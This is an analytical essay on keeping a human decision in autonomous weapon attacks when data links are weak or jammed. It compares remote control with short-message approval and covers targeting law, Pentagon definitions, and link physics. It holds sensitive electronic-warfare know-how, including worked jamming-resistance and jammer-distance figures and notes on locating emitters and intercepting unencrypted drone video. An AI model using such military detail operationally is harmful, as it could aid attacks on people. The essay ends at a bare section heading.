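# Controlling Autonomous Weapons over Weak Links: Remote Control or Short Messages

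## The choice between remote control and short messages

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Writers on the subject commonly use this definition. Commanders often still want a human to decide on each attack, especially where civilians may be close to the target. That human is usually somewhere else, so the decision has to reach the weapon over a radio, satellite, acoustic or cable data link. Some links can carry live video, but distance, limited bandwidth or enemy jamming (transmitting noise or false signals so that a receiver cannot read the wanted one) can leave a link able to carry little or no data.

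In a hypothetical case, a commander sends an armed, unmanned aircraft to search a sector of the front for enemy air-defence vehicles. The aircraft finds one beside a farmhouse that may be occupied. The commander is at a headquarters far behind the front, the vehicle could drive off at any moment, and somebody has to decide whether to attack it.

If the link carries video, she can use remote control. She watches the farmhouse through the aircraft's camera, has a pilot steer the aircraft round to the other side of the building, looks for a car in the yard or smoke from the chimney, and then orders the attack or calls it off. If the link carries only a little data, she can use a short-message exchange. The aircraft flies and searches by itself, sends her a small packet with what it has found and how much harm to civilians it predicts, and waits for a yes or a no. A human decides either way,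 but in a short-message exchange she has to rely on a machine's summary instead of seeing the farmhouse for herself.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for these arrangements describe the human's place in a loop of finding a target, deciding and striking. A human is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot attack until she approves. She is *on the loop* if the weapon attacks unless she stops it. She is *out of the loop* if she has no part in the attack after activation. A short-message exchange keeps the commander in the loop for the attack, but she does not fly the weapon or search for the target.

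| Form of control | Who moves and searches | Who decides on the attack | If no message gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control (in the loop) | A human, or the weapon while a human watches | A human watching the sensor feed | No attack, unless earlier orders allow one |
| Short-message exchange | The weapon | A human reading the weapon's data | No attack, unless earlier orders allow one |
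| On the loop | The weapon | The weapon, unless a human stops it | The attack goes ahead |
| Out of the loop | The weapon | The weapon, within its orders | No difference |

Writers differ on what "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, a paper for a NATO-affiliated air power centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) give the human in the loop complete control to start or stop the automation, and the human on the loop control over its planning only. Most writers instead treat the power to stop the automation as the mark of being on the loop. The paper's other pair of terms is more useful here. Under "management by consent", the machine acts only if a human approves, and under "management by exception", it acts unless a human objects. Cowen and Williams prefer consent, because people who merely supervise a machine tend to trust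 its output and stop looking for evidence against it. They make an exception for situations in which there is almost no time to respond, which is a large exception because their subject is hypersonic weapons.

The difference between control by consent and control by exception matters much more on a weak link. Suppose the aircraft over the farmhouse works by exception, and the commander sees a reason to stop it, but jamming blocks her order. The aircraft attacks. The plan put her on the loop, but she was in fact out of it, though nobody had chosen that. If the aircraft needed her consent, a blocked message would leave it waiting. Being on the loop therefore demands less of the commander's attention but does little to overcome a bad link, since her veto has to arrive at exactly the moment when it matters.

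A single machine can use more than one of these forms. The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023), in *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems), imagines a fighter jet that carries a pilot for complicated ground attacks, flies some other missions by remote control, and switches to partial or full autonomy where there are no civilians. He calls this sliding autonomy. A small extension of this idea is to switch within one mission. In the running case, a pilot could steer the aircraft as far as the front, let it fly and search by itself once the video breaks up, and take over again if the video returns while it circles the farmhouse.

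### What the commander has to judge

The commander has to consider proportionality because of the farmhouse. This rule prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the wording of the International Committee of the Red Cross's compilation of customary law. Zając points out that the question arises only if civilians or civilian objects are close enough to be harmed and precautions cannot remove the danger. One such precaution would be to wait for the vehicle to drive on, if it does and the aircraft has enough fuel. Proportionality depends on what the commander could expect before the attack, not on the actual outcome.

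Zając, following the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso, divides the judgment into three parts. The collateral damage estimate predicts the incidental harm from using a particular weapon against a particular target at a given place and time. Here, that is the harm that a missile that destroys the vehicle would do to the farmhouse and anyone inside. The anticipated military advantage is the concrete and direct gain expected from the attack, and its size depends on plans that a camera cannot show. Zając gives the example of a single tank, which may not matter much until it blocks the road that a commander has picked for a major offensive. The third part, the judgment of excessiveness, weighs the expected harm against the expected gain, although the two have no common unit.

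His argument requires these parts to be separable, so that different people, or a person and a machine, can each do one of them. He thinks software can produce the estimate, because predicting the effects of an explosion is physics and military staffs already use programs for it. He also holds that software can't judge whether the harm is excessive unless it has human-level understanding. That division fits the farmhouse case well, because the aircraft is over the house and the commander knows the plan, so a message containing the estimate lets the commander combine the aircraft's information with the plan. The argument is weakest where it treats the estimate as physics. Physics covers the blast and fragments, but the estimate is worth little without a judgment about whether a family is asleep upstairs, which depends on perception and guesswork.

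### Why not simply take remote control?

A brief passage in Zając's article raises the question of when short messages make sense. The passage concerns missions much like the invented one, in which a commander sends a weapon to find and destroy air-defence vehicles, tanks or guns in a given sector within a given time. One cautious policy would forbid any attack that might do more than negligible harm to civilians. Zając adds that the weapon could "dial in" to a human commander, who would assess the collateral damage. He considers this the best approach wherever one's own side has the advantage in communications. With links that good, headquarters could also keep sending the weapon updated assessments of each target's value.

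He then considers an objection to his own proposal. If the link is good enough to exchange orders and updates with the weapon, a human could control it remotely instead. He tentatively answers that limited bandwidth or enemy interference might let only small packets through, which would allow a limited exchange of information but not remote control. The machine would then send its collateral damage estimate to the commander, who would judge proportionality and send back instructions for the machine to follow.

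In the dial-in version, a human assesses the collateral damage. When the link can carry only small packets, the machine makes the assessment and the human receives the result. Zając does not remark on this change. Besides reducing speed and picture quality, the weaker link moves one part of the judgment from the commander to the machine, just when she has the fewest means of checking the answer.

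Zając also acknowledges that the reply does not cover every case. Even the short exchange may fail, he writes, because of communications problems or the pace of the fighting, which he calls two of the chief reasons for deploying autonomous weapons. Jamming heavy enough to stop the video may also stop the packets. If the air-defence vehicle is about to fire on friendly aircraft, the exchange may take too long even over a good link, since the commander has to read the message and think. For such cases he turns to instructions that commanders set in advance.

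Short messages are useful only when the link is too poor for video but good enough for a message, and the target stays put long enough for an answer. Zając doesn't measure how common these conditions are, and an article on ethics could hardly do so. The exchange has little practical use if they are rare, but if they hold along long stretches of a contested front, it may be the only way to keep a human decision in attacks near civilians.

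Short messages could also save staff, even if the link were perfect. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that one small strike drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people to operate, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to attack. A commander who only answers messages could in principle serve many aircraft, although this does not show that she would decide well.

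### Is a weapon that waits still autonomous?

The US definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do without further intervention. An aircraft that must wait for the commander's answer before every attack seems to fall outside this definition, but Zając, who adopts it, still calls the aircraft an autonomous weapon.

Part of the trouble is that the Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do once activated, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what it *is intended* to do, which is to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The aircraft over the farmhouse may fit both definitions, since it may be able to attack alone but have orders to wait.

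The rest of the directive's glossary largely settles how to classify the aircraft. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select the target. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a general class or type of target. The commander's original order to look for air-defence vehicles in a sector therefore did not select a target. Her "yes" to the message does select one, because it concerns a particular vehicle, the one beside the farmhouse. As long as the aircraft must wait for that answer, it operates as a semi-autonomous weapon. If she changes its orders in mid-flight so that it may attack any air-defence vehicle it finds, it becomes an autonomous weapon with no change to its hardware. For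 official approval, the department treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous.

The Altius, a real drone, shows the same split. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), it can carry out a whole mission by itself, and its maker, Anduril, has marketed it with an "operator on the loop". In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final call on whether to engage. The Altius could therefore be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends on both a weapon's capacity to act alone and the choice to let it do so. That seems right, but a capacity built into the hardware remains if someone later makes a different choice, so it is worth continuing to ask about both.

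The directive defines an operator as a person, so approval from a program at headquarters would not make the weapon semi-autonomous, even if the aircraft always waited for it. CSIS wants the definition to cover such command software explicitly, arguing that software increasingly selects the targets. The directive's wording may soon change because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

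Official statements have made the matter harder to follow. A defence official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the department maintains in the directive that a human operator has always been in the loop when it uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text contains no such rule. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and defines a class of weapons that need no operator after activation. Bloomberg reviewed the US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, for NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine contrasts systems in which a human initiates actions with future ones in which AI does so under human monitoring. The short-message exchange falls between the two, since the aircraft starts the conversation and the commander starts the attack. The Congressional Research Service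 (2026) notes that international forums use no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

Autonomy is easier to understand task by task than as a property of the whole machine. Most of today's drones need a continuous link to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire, according to CSIS. A designer can automate the first few of these tasks and leave the decision to fire to a person. Just Security reports that the drones of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal, while operators still picked the final target groups on their screens. The directive draws a similar line by excluding unarmed aircraft, however autonomously they fly. With short messages, the aircraft moves and searches on its own, as it must to work beyond the reach of video, but a person still decides whether to attack.

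Searching and deciding are not completely separate, because the search shapes the decision. The commander can refuse any target that the aircraft reports, but she will not learn of any it misses. If the aircraft mistakes a farmer's lorry for an air-defence vehicle, she will base her decision on that mistake.

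## What bandwidth limits and jamming do to a link

The commander can look at the farmhouse for herself only if the link carries data fast enough for video. The number of bits a link carries each second is its data rate. People often call this bandwidth, but strictly, bandwidth is the width of the band of radio frequencies the signal occupies, measured in hertz. A wide band allows a high data rate only if the signal is strong enough compared with everything else that reaches the receiver.

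The running case uses three illustrative rates. Video needs about 4 Mbit/s (four million bits per second). In a test described by the satellite operator Intelsat (2023), a small aircraft antenna sent full-motion, high-definition video at 3.9 Mbit/s. A middling link carries 50 kbit/s, the most that developers could count on in a US programme for drones in jammed areas, according to an expert interviewed by the journalist Kelsey Atherton. A very slow link carries 1 kbit/s, just below the 1.2 to 2.4 kbit/s of the channels for mission orders in Air Combat Command's *Communication Integration and Interoperability*, part of an early US Air Force plan for operating drones.

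### The most that a link can carry

In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every noisy link has a maximum rate at which it can carry data with almost no errors. If jamming behaves like extra noise, that maximum is

C = W log₂(1 + S / (N + J))

Here C is the capacity in bits per second and W is the bandwidth in hertz. S, N and J are the powers, in watts, of the wanted signal, the natural noise and the jamming that reach the receiver in that band. The logarithm is to base 2. No radio can exceed this limit, and real radios fall some way short of it.

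Suppose the aircraft's link uses a band 20 MHz wide, and the jamming is so much stronger than the natural noise that N hardly matters. If the jamming is exactly as strong as the signal, the capacity is 20 Mbit/s and video fits easily. If the jamming is 80 times as strong as the signal, the capacity drops to about 360 kbit/s, which is too little for the video but enough for the 50 kbit/s link. At 4,000 times the signal, the capacity is only about 7 kbit/s, which is still enough for the 1 kbit/s link.

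Capacity therefore shrinks under jamming but never quite reaches zero. According to the trade magazine High Frequency Electronics, once the noise is stronger than the signal, capacity falls in proportion to the signal-to-noise ratio, so doubling the jamming roughly halves what the link can carry. A radio that can send data more slowly keeps working for longer than one that can't. Video can also be slowed a little. The early Predator, a US drone, sent 30 frames a second over its 4.5 Mbit/s radio link and seven over its 1.5 Mbit/s satellite link. Below some rate, however, an operator can't use the video to judge whether anyone is at home.

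### Why the slow link survives

At 4 Mbit/s each bit lasts a quarter of a microsecond. At 1 kbit/s it lasts a millisecond, 4,000 times as long, so a transmitter of the same power puts 4,000 times as much energy into each bit. The receiver adds up its input over the whole millisecond. The signal accumulates steadily, while the jamming fluctuates at random and partly cancels itself out.

Military radios usually exploit this through spread spectrum. *Theory of Spread-Spectrum Communications* (Pickholtz, Schilling and Milstein, 1982) defines this as sending a signal over a wider band than the information needs, according to a code that the receiver also holds. In the direct-sequence version, the transmitter multiplies each data bit by a fast, random-looking sequence of +1s and −1s. The receiver multiplies the incoming signal by the same sequence, which restores the original bit because +1 and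 −1 both square to 1. The jamming does not match the sequence, so the same multiplication spreads it across the whole band, and a filter keeps only the narrow slice that contains the data.

The resulting advantage over the jammer is the processing gain, W/R, where W is the bandwidth and R is the data rate. Pickholtz and colleagues estimate that when the jammer delivers nine times as much energy as the data and the processing gain is 200, about 1.5 bits in a million are received incorrectly.

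They warn against treating the processing gain as the whole of a link's resistance, because the receiver still needs the signal to stand out by some minimum amount. The energy received per bit, E, is S/R, and the jamming power in each hertz of the band, J₀, is J/W. Dividing one by the other gives

E/J₀ = (S/J) × (W/R)

If the radio needs E/J₀ to be at least 5, it can withstand jamming up to (W/R)/5 times as strong as its own signal. The table shows this limit for the three links, each with the same 20 MHz band and signal power. It also gives the ratios in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten.

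| Data rate | Processing gain W/R | Strongest jamming the link withstands | Distance at which the same jammer breaks the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Mbit/s (video) | 5 (7 dB) | As strong as the signal (0 dB) | 63 km |
| 50 kbit/s | 400 (26 dB) | 80 times the signal (19 dB) | 7 km |
| 1 kbit/s | 20,000 (43 dB) | 4,000 times the signal (36 dB) | 1 km |

The last column assumes a jammer just powerful enough to break up the video from 63 km away. In free space, received power falls with the square of the distance. To break up a link that withstands 4,000 times more jamming, the same jammer must therefore be closer by a factor of the square root of 4,000, or about 63, which puts it about 1 km away. The 20 MHz band and the required ratio of 5 are arbitrary, but they do not affect the factor of 4,000, which is the ratio between the two data rates.

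The same arithmetic applies when distance alone weakens the link. The 1 kbit/s link could in principle reach 63 times as far as the video link with the same power, or match its range with 1/4,000 of the power.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The comparison holds only if the slow link keeps the whole 20 MHz band. A cheap message radio may use a band only a few kilohertz wide, which makes its W/R no larger than the video link's. Such a radio can still get through when a jammer spreads its power over many frequencies, but it loses most of its advantage once the enemy concentrates power on its channel.

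Spreading also works only against a jammer that has limited power and doesn't know the code. Pickholtz and colleagues point out that it serves no purpose against white noise of unlimited power. A jammer can do more damage by concentrating its power than by behaving like steady noise. In their example, a radio hops among 100 frequencies, which gives it a respectable processing gain of 100, but a jammer that covers just one of those frequencies can still spoil an unacceptable share of the bits. Adding error-correcting codes and shuffling the order of the bits lets the receiver reconstruct what it lost on one frequency from what arrived on the others.

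The factor of 63 also depends on the signals travelling through free space. Close to the ground, reflections can make received power fall with roughly the fourth power of distance, and the jammer could then come only about eight times closer. A jammer at very short range may also overload the receiver's electronics, which changing the data rate would not prevent. The receiver must also align its copy of the code almost perfectly in time with the incoming signal during the jamming. The 36 dB is therefore an upper estimate for many real radios, though even a tenth of that power advantage, a factor of 400, would be large.

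None of this covers forged messages, and a false "yes" from the enemy would be worse than no answer. The usual protection is a cryptographic check that only the commander's equipment can produce, which adds some bits to every message.

### Getting out is easier than getting in

Jamming affects receivers but not transmitters, so the position of each receiver matters more than the distance between the aircraft and headquarters. In the running case, the aircraft circles over enemy territory, perhaps near a jammer, while the commander's receiver is far behind the front.

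Suppose the aircraft and a jammer are each 100 km from headquarters and 5 km from each other. All three transmit with the same power, equally in every direction. At headquarters, the aircraft's signal and the jamming are equally strong because they have travelled the same distance, so by the figures in the table even video barely gets through. At the aircraft, the jamming comes from a twentieth of the distance and is 400 times as strong as the commander's signal. She could watch the farmhouse, but she could reach the aircraft only over the 1 kbit/s link, not at 50 kbit/s.

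If the jammer is 20 times as powerful, the video fails, but the aircraft can still send a single picture and its estimate of the harm at 50 kbit/s. The commander receives the question but cannot answer it, because the jamming at the aircraft is 8,000 times as strong as her signal, too much even for 1 kbit/s. If the jammer is on the ground, the real difference between the jamming at the aircraft and at headquarters is even greater, because the curve of the Earth shields headquarters from most of the jammer's power.

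Her answer, however, can be very short. A yes or no with its cryptographic check might take 200 bits. At 100 bit/s it would need two seconds and would withstand jamming 40,000 times as strong as the signal, so it would still get through. Headquarters can usually also use a stronger transmitter and an antenna that points at the aircraft. The Common Data Link, a US standard for reconnaissance aircraft, already runs at 274 Mbit/s from the aircraft to the ground but only 200 kbit/s from the ground to the aircraft, according to Air Combat Command. With equal power and bandwidth in both directions, that difference alone would make the link to the aircraft about 1,400 times as resistant to jamming as the link from it.

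Jamming one direction can leave messages in both directions unconfirmed. The aircraft cannot receive confirmation that its message arrived because the jammer blocks the reply, and the commander cannot tell whether her answer arrived if the aircraft has stopped transmitting. A satellite between them adds another receiver that an enemy can jam, and because many users may share it, jamming it can cut both directions at once.

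### Delay, hills and crowded bands

Latency is the delay between an event at the weapon and the arrival of the human's response to it. Many communications satellites orbit about 36,000 km above the equator, so a radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and back down. Sending a picture to the operator and a command back to the weapon therefore takes at least half a second. Equipment along the way adds more delay. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* puts the delay from the United States to a drone over Yemen at about a second, and pilots have to allow for it when they steer or fire. An air-defence vehicle driving at 50 km/h moves about 14 metres in that time.

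Because of this delay, Air Combat Command at first allowed satellite control of the Predator only on flights to and from the target area. The delay evidently made remote control awkward but not impossible. CorpWatch describes how crews in the United States later routinely flew drones by satellite, while a crew near the runway handled take-off and landing.

For short messages, a one-second transit delay matters very little, but the time needed to send all the bits can matter a great deal. A message of 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) takes eight seconds at 1 kbit/s and less than a fifth of a second at 50 kbit/s. A photograph of 100 kilobytes takes 16 seconds at 50 kbit/s but more than 13 minutes at 1 kbit/s, and the vehicle may have left by then. The slow links that best survive jamming are therefore the least able to send the commander a photograph showing the house.

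Hills and the horizon block most radio links built for high data rates, even when they carry little data. Over smooth ground, an aircraft at 3,000 metres can reach a ten-metre mast about 240 km away. If it descends to 300 metres to look for a car in the farmhouse yard, its reach drops to about 84 km, and a ridge may block the link at a shorter distance. Descending would give the commander the most information about the farmhouse, but it can also break her link to the aircraft. Terrain sometimes helps, since a ridge may also block the jammer's signal.

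Friendly users compete for the same frequencies. According to Breaking Defense's *Army robotics official* (2022), bandwidth is scarce even before an enemy interferes. An officer responsible for US Army robotics told the outlet that soldiers would be "hard pressed" to control several robots at once. The capacity that carries one 4 Mbit/s video stream could in principle carry 4,000 exchanges at 1 kbit/s, but users who spread their signals over the same band add to one another's noise, which counts towards J in Shannon's formula.

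Satellites are crowded too. *SATCOM Supply Versus Demand and the Impact on Remotely Piloted Aircraft ISR* (Baghal, 2016), a paper for the US Air Force's staff college, describes how drone video came to depend on leased commercial satellites. A 2010 plan to raise the number of daily drone patrols from 45 to 65 required a data rate 600% higher, largely because of better sensors. The commercial satellites had no protection against jamming, and an analysis for Congress recorded 50 cases of interference with satellites in US military use during 16 months of the Iraq war, though some may not have been hostile. A commander who loses her video feed may not know whether an enemy or a friendly unit caused the loss, and the cause affects what she can do.

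### Any transmission can give the sender away

A radio signal that reaches the commander also reaches anyone else in range with a suitable receiver. Two receivers in different places can each measure the direction the signal comes from, and the sender is where the two lines cross. An aircraft that sends live video transmits continuously, which gives the enemy plenty of time to locate it. A jammer can be located the same way, because it also has to transmit.

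Short bursts reduce the danger of detection. The 8,000-bit message is on the air for only 0.16 seconds at 50 kbit/s, and an enemy listening on another frequency will miss it. But an automatic receiver that covers the whole band may catch it, and each time the aircraft repeats the message for lack of an answer, the enemy gets another chance. At the same power, the burst also withstands only a fiftieth of the jamming that an eight-second version would, so the aircraft has to choose whether to guard against detection or jamming. Spreading the signal over a wide band helps with both. It lowers the power at each frequency, so a listener without the code may not notice the signal, though this works less well the closer the listener is.

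Receiving, by contrast, gives away little or nothing. A weapon could receive new orders without transmitting, but it would have to transmit to send the commander an estimate.

The enemy may also read what it intercepts. Baghal reports that hackers in Iraq and Afghanistan picked up Predator video with a $26 program, and that the operators had left the video unencrypted because encryption slowed the link. Encrypting a few thousand bits slows the link much less, which is a modest advantage of short messages.

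### Radio, satellite, sound and cable

The kind of link matters as much as its data rate. Within about 100 nautical miles (185 km) of its ground station, the early Predator used line-of-sight radio. Farther away, it used either a 1.5 Mbit/s satellite link or an older 16 kbit/s one, which carried still pictures. SpaceNews later reported that a small aircraft terminal had reached 45 Mbit/s by satellite in a demonstration. An executive involved said that drones' backup satellite links were still slow, and that a crew under jamming had to switch links by hand, which takes time.

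| Link | Data rate | Delay | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-of-sight radio | 4.5 Mbit/s on the early Predator; up to 274 Mbit/s on the Common Data Link (Air Combat Command) | Under a millisecond of travel over 185 km | Horizon and hills; a jammer near the receiver |
| Satellite | 16 kbit/s to 1.5 Mbit/s on the early Predator (Air Combat Command); 45 Mbit/s in a later test (SpaceNews) | About a second from the US to Yemen (CorpWatch) | Crowding; jamming of the satellite or the aircraft |
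| Underwater sound | From hundreds of bits to tens of kilobits per second, less at long range | About 13 seconds out and back over 10 km | Echoes, silent zones, detection |
| Cable | Enough for video over optical fibre | Negligible | Limited length; snagging and breaking |

The figures for sound and cable are order-of-magnitude values from textbooks. A cable is nearly immune to radio jamming and gives off almost no signal an enemy could detect, so both sides in Ukraine control some drones through spools of optical fibre. But an aircraft searching a whole sector for hours would soon run out of cable.

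Wi-Fi and GPS signals cut out below a metre or two under water, according to a roboticist quoted in the University of Michigan's *Speaking like dolphins, a robot fleet takes on underwater tasks*. Unmanned submarines therefore communicate mostly by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second, some 200,000 times slower than radio. Hydro International's *Can I Communicate with My AUV?* (an AUV is an autonomous underwater vehicle) explains that echoes from the surface and the seabed smear the signal out in time, while the moving surface shifts its frequency. Slower transmission helps against the echoes. In deep water, differences in the speed of sound bend the signal and leave "shadow zones" where acoustic communication is impossible at any data rate.

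Very low radio frequencies are an exception, since they penetrate tens of metres of seawater and can carry slow text to a submarine. Sending them takes an enormous antenna, so the submarine can listen but not reply. Its position is the reverse of the aircraft's near the jammer, because it could receive the commander's answer but would have to use sound or raise an antenna above the surface to send its question.

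Communicating can put at risk the stealth that makes a submarine useful. *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas, 2016) argues that any emission may betray a submarine's presence and location, and concludes that an unmanned one must be able to operate autonomously to be effective. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes whether communication is possible from whether it is desirable. Silence hides the vehicle and gives an enemy fewer openings to jam it or take it over, but it also prevents its owners from updating its orders, checking that it works or even knowing where it is. UNIDIR is most concerned about weapons that lie in wait for long periods, because a war could end without the message reaching them. Better modems would not fully solve this problem,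 since a navy might still prefer silence.

Sparrow and Lucas consider a compromise close to the short-message exchange, in which the weapon consults a human whenever the risk of hitting an illegitimate target passes a set threshold. They doubt it will remain attractive against an enemy able to attack communications, partly because a submarine would have to send and receive in real time. This objection is stronger against remote control than against short messages, which need only a few seconds of transmission and can tolerate a slow reply. But even one short transmission may reveal the submarine's position to an enemy already close to it.

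They also raise the counterargument that the law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and a vessel without a crew can take risks that would be unreasonable to ask of sailors. It might therefore have to surface, or wait for a human's permission, even if this exposed it. They reply that losing the vessel could endanger friendly forces who were relying on it. This reply is strong for a submarine that guards a convoy, but much weaker for a cheap drone over a farmhouse, which its owners may expect to lose anyway.

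## Remote control with a human in the loop

In remote control, the weapon sends pictures to an operator, who sends commands back. This cycle repeats many times a second, and a weak link can disrupt any step of it.

### The control cycle

An encoder on board the weapon compresses the camera's video, because raw video would overwhelm almost any radio link. The encoder typically sends a complete picture every second or two and, in between, only what has changed since the last frame. At 4 Mbit/s and 30 frames a second, each frame gets about 17 kilobytes on average. At the control station, a decoder rebuilds the picture. The human looks at it, decides what to do, and moves a stick or presses a button. The command travels back, and the weapon turns, points its camera or attacks. The next frames show whether the command worked.

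Every step takes time. The table gives illustrative delays for a small drone whose pilot flies it by radio from 10 km away and a large drone whose crew controls it by satellite from another continent.

| Step | Small drone, radio | Large drone, satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and encoder produce a frame | 30 ms | 150 ms |
| Frame travels to the operator | Under 1 ms | 300 ms |
| Decoder and screen show it | 20 ms | 100 ms |
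| Human reacts | 250 ms | 250 ms |
| Command travels back | 5 ms | 300 ms |
| Weapon begins to respond | 50 ms | 100 ms |
| Total | About 0.36 s | 1.2 s |

Experimenters usually exclude the human's reaction time when they report the delay. Without it, the delay here is about 0.1 seconds for the small drone and 0.95 seconds for the large one. A person can press a button within a quarter of a second of a light coming on, but needs longer to recognise that a figure in the farmyard is a child.

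A link that is too slow for the video makes these delays grow. If the encoder produces 4 Mbit/s and the link carries only 1 Mbit/s, each second of video takes four seconds to send, so the operator falls another three seconds behind with every second of video. To prevent this, the designer can keep a quarter of the frames, or keep them all and give each a quarter of the data. The better choice depends on what the operator is doing, because steering needs frequent pictures, while looking for a face at a window needs sharp ones.

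The error from a lost frame can last much longer than a thirtieth of a second. Later frames record only changes, so the error stays on the screen until the next complete picture arrives. Having the weapon resend the frame requires another trip over the link, which is usually too slow for steering. Many small drones avoid the problem by using analogue video, which fills with static under interference instead of freezing.

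Commands need far less data. The control station repeats steering commands dozens of times a second, so losing one hardly matters. An order to attack or to break off is different. The operator may give it only once, so the weapon has to acknowledge it. Until the acknowledgement arrives, the operator doesn't know whether the order got through.

### Measured effects on operators

Researchers studied these problems long before the war in Ukraine. In *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots*, Chen, Haas and Barnes (2007) reviewed more than 150 papers for the US Army Research Laboratory. They warn that controlling a robot from a distance can make the operator less aware of its surroundings and the mission less effective. The causes they examine include delay and low frame rates.

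Even a short delay makes aiming slower and less accurate. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (MacKenzie and Ware, 1993), people moved a cursor onto targets on a screen with up to 225 milliseconds of added delay. At the longest delay, each movement took 64% longer than with almost no delay, and errors rose by 214%. This is probably because people overcorrect. For example, a pilot who sees the drone still drifting left adds more right stick, although the first correction is already on its way, and the drone then swings too far right.

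Once the delay reaches about a second, operators of ground robots and robot arms tend to make a small movement, stop, and wait to see the result, which is safe but slow. Mellinkoff, Spydell and colleagues measured the slowdown in experiments for lunar exploration, in which people drove a rover through unfamiliar, Moon-like terrain and looked for things worth studying. With a 2.6-second delay, about what an operator on Earth would face with a rover on the far side of the Moon, exploration took 150% longer than with a delay of 0.4 seconds or less. A drone flying at a target can't stop and wait, so the same delay would make its pilot miss more often.

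Frame rate matters less for searching than for handling objects. In a separate experiment, Mellinkoff and colleagues varied the frame rate and concluded that operators need at least five frames a second to explore effectively. Guidance based on studies of remote handling sets a higher minimum, of more than 15 frames a second to place an object accurately and more than 25 when the operator also has to grasp it. A drone flying at 100 km/h moves 5.6 metres between frames at five frames a second and less than two metres at 15. An operator might therefore still be able to look for people around the farmhouse after the link had become too poor for flying.

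None of these experiments involved weapons, jamming or civilians. A rover's driver looks for rocks that don't move, and a delay only makes the drive take longer. The numbers are a fair guide to how steering gets worse, but they are weak evidence of how well a crew under pressure would notice a person in a doorway.

Delay also adds mental effort, because the operator has to work out where the weapon is now from a picture of where it was. Software can help by drawing the weapon's predicted position on the screen. It can predict the weapon's path fairly well, but not whether someone is about to come out of a house. *Latency issues*, a passage from Steven LaValle's textbook on virtual reality, describes another remedy. If the camera sends a whole panorama, the viewer can look around without waiting for the network. But a panorama needs more data, so it is poorly suited to a weak link.

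### Large drones and first-person-view drones

A large drone can tolerate a one-second delay because an autopilot keeps it level and on course while the crew sets its heading and altitude and points the camera. It circles several kilometres up, and continues to do so if the picture freezes for two seconds. The crew needs quick responses mainly for take-off, landing and guiding a missile.

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying an explosive charge, sees through its camera and flies it into the target. At 100 km/h the drone covers 10 metres during the 0.36-second cycle. With the satellite delay it would cover 33 metres, several times the length of the vehicle beside the farmhouse, so FPV pilots need a fast link all the way to impact.

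A radio link is most likely to fail in the last seconds of the drone's flight. As the drone drops towards the ground, trees, buildings and folds in the land block the signal, and it may be flying straight at a jammer that protects the target. Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that cutting the link removes the operator's guidance on the final approach. Target lock can keep the drone on the target its operator chose after the link fails, but the operator can no longer see what is in front of the drone.

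Either drone could attack the vehicle beside the farmhouse. The large drone could watch the building for hours through a zoom lens before it fired a missile. The FPV drone would get much closer and might fly past the windows, but it could look for only a few minutes before its battery ran out.

### What live control gives the decision

The commander in the running case knows what the vehicle is worth, and live video lets her add her own knowledge of how people behave. Washing on a line suggests that someone lives in the house, and a tractor left with its door open suggests that someone has just run inside. She can use such clues even if nobody listed them in advance. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) that the software in today's drones compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match, without understanding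 the situation as an operator does. Iryna Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told the outlet that her company uses such software to make the final correction to the route, but that a human should still make the final decision.

Live control also lets the crew take a last look and break off the attack. How late they can do this depends on the delay and on how sharply the weapon can turn. Suppose a missile that accepts commands in flight is approaching a vehicle at 300 metres a second when a child runs into the yard. If the missile can accelerate sideways at 20 m/s², it needs about 3.2 seconds to land 100 metres away from the vehicle. The control cycle adds 1.2 seconds, so the crew's last chance comes 4.4 seconds before impact, when the missile is still 1.3 km away.

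An FPV drone with a small charge might need to miss by only 10 metres. At a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s² that takes 1.4 seconds, so with the shorter control cycle its pilot could still turn it away about 50 metres from the vehicle. If the operator hesitated for one more second, the last point for turning away would be 28 metres farther from the target for the drone and 300 metres farther for the missile.

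People watching a clear video can still miss what is in it. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after Americans had followed the target's car by drone for hours. The US Air Force's inspector general later found that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. The link worked, but the people watching misread what they saw. Live video gives the commander a valuable opportunity to spot civilians, but the quality of the link is a poor guide to whether she will use it well.

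### The cost in people and in dependence on the link

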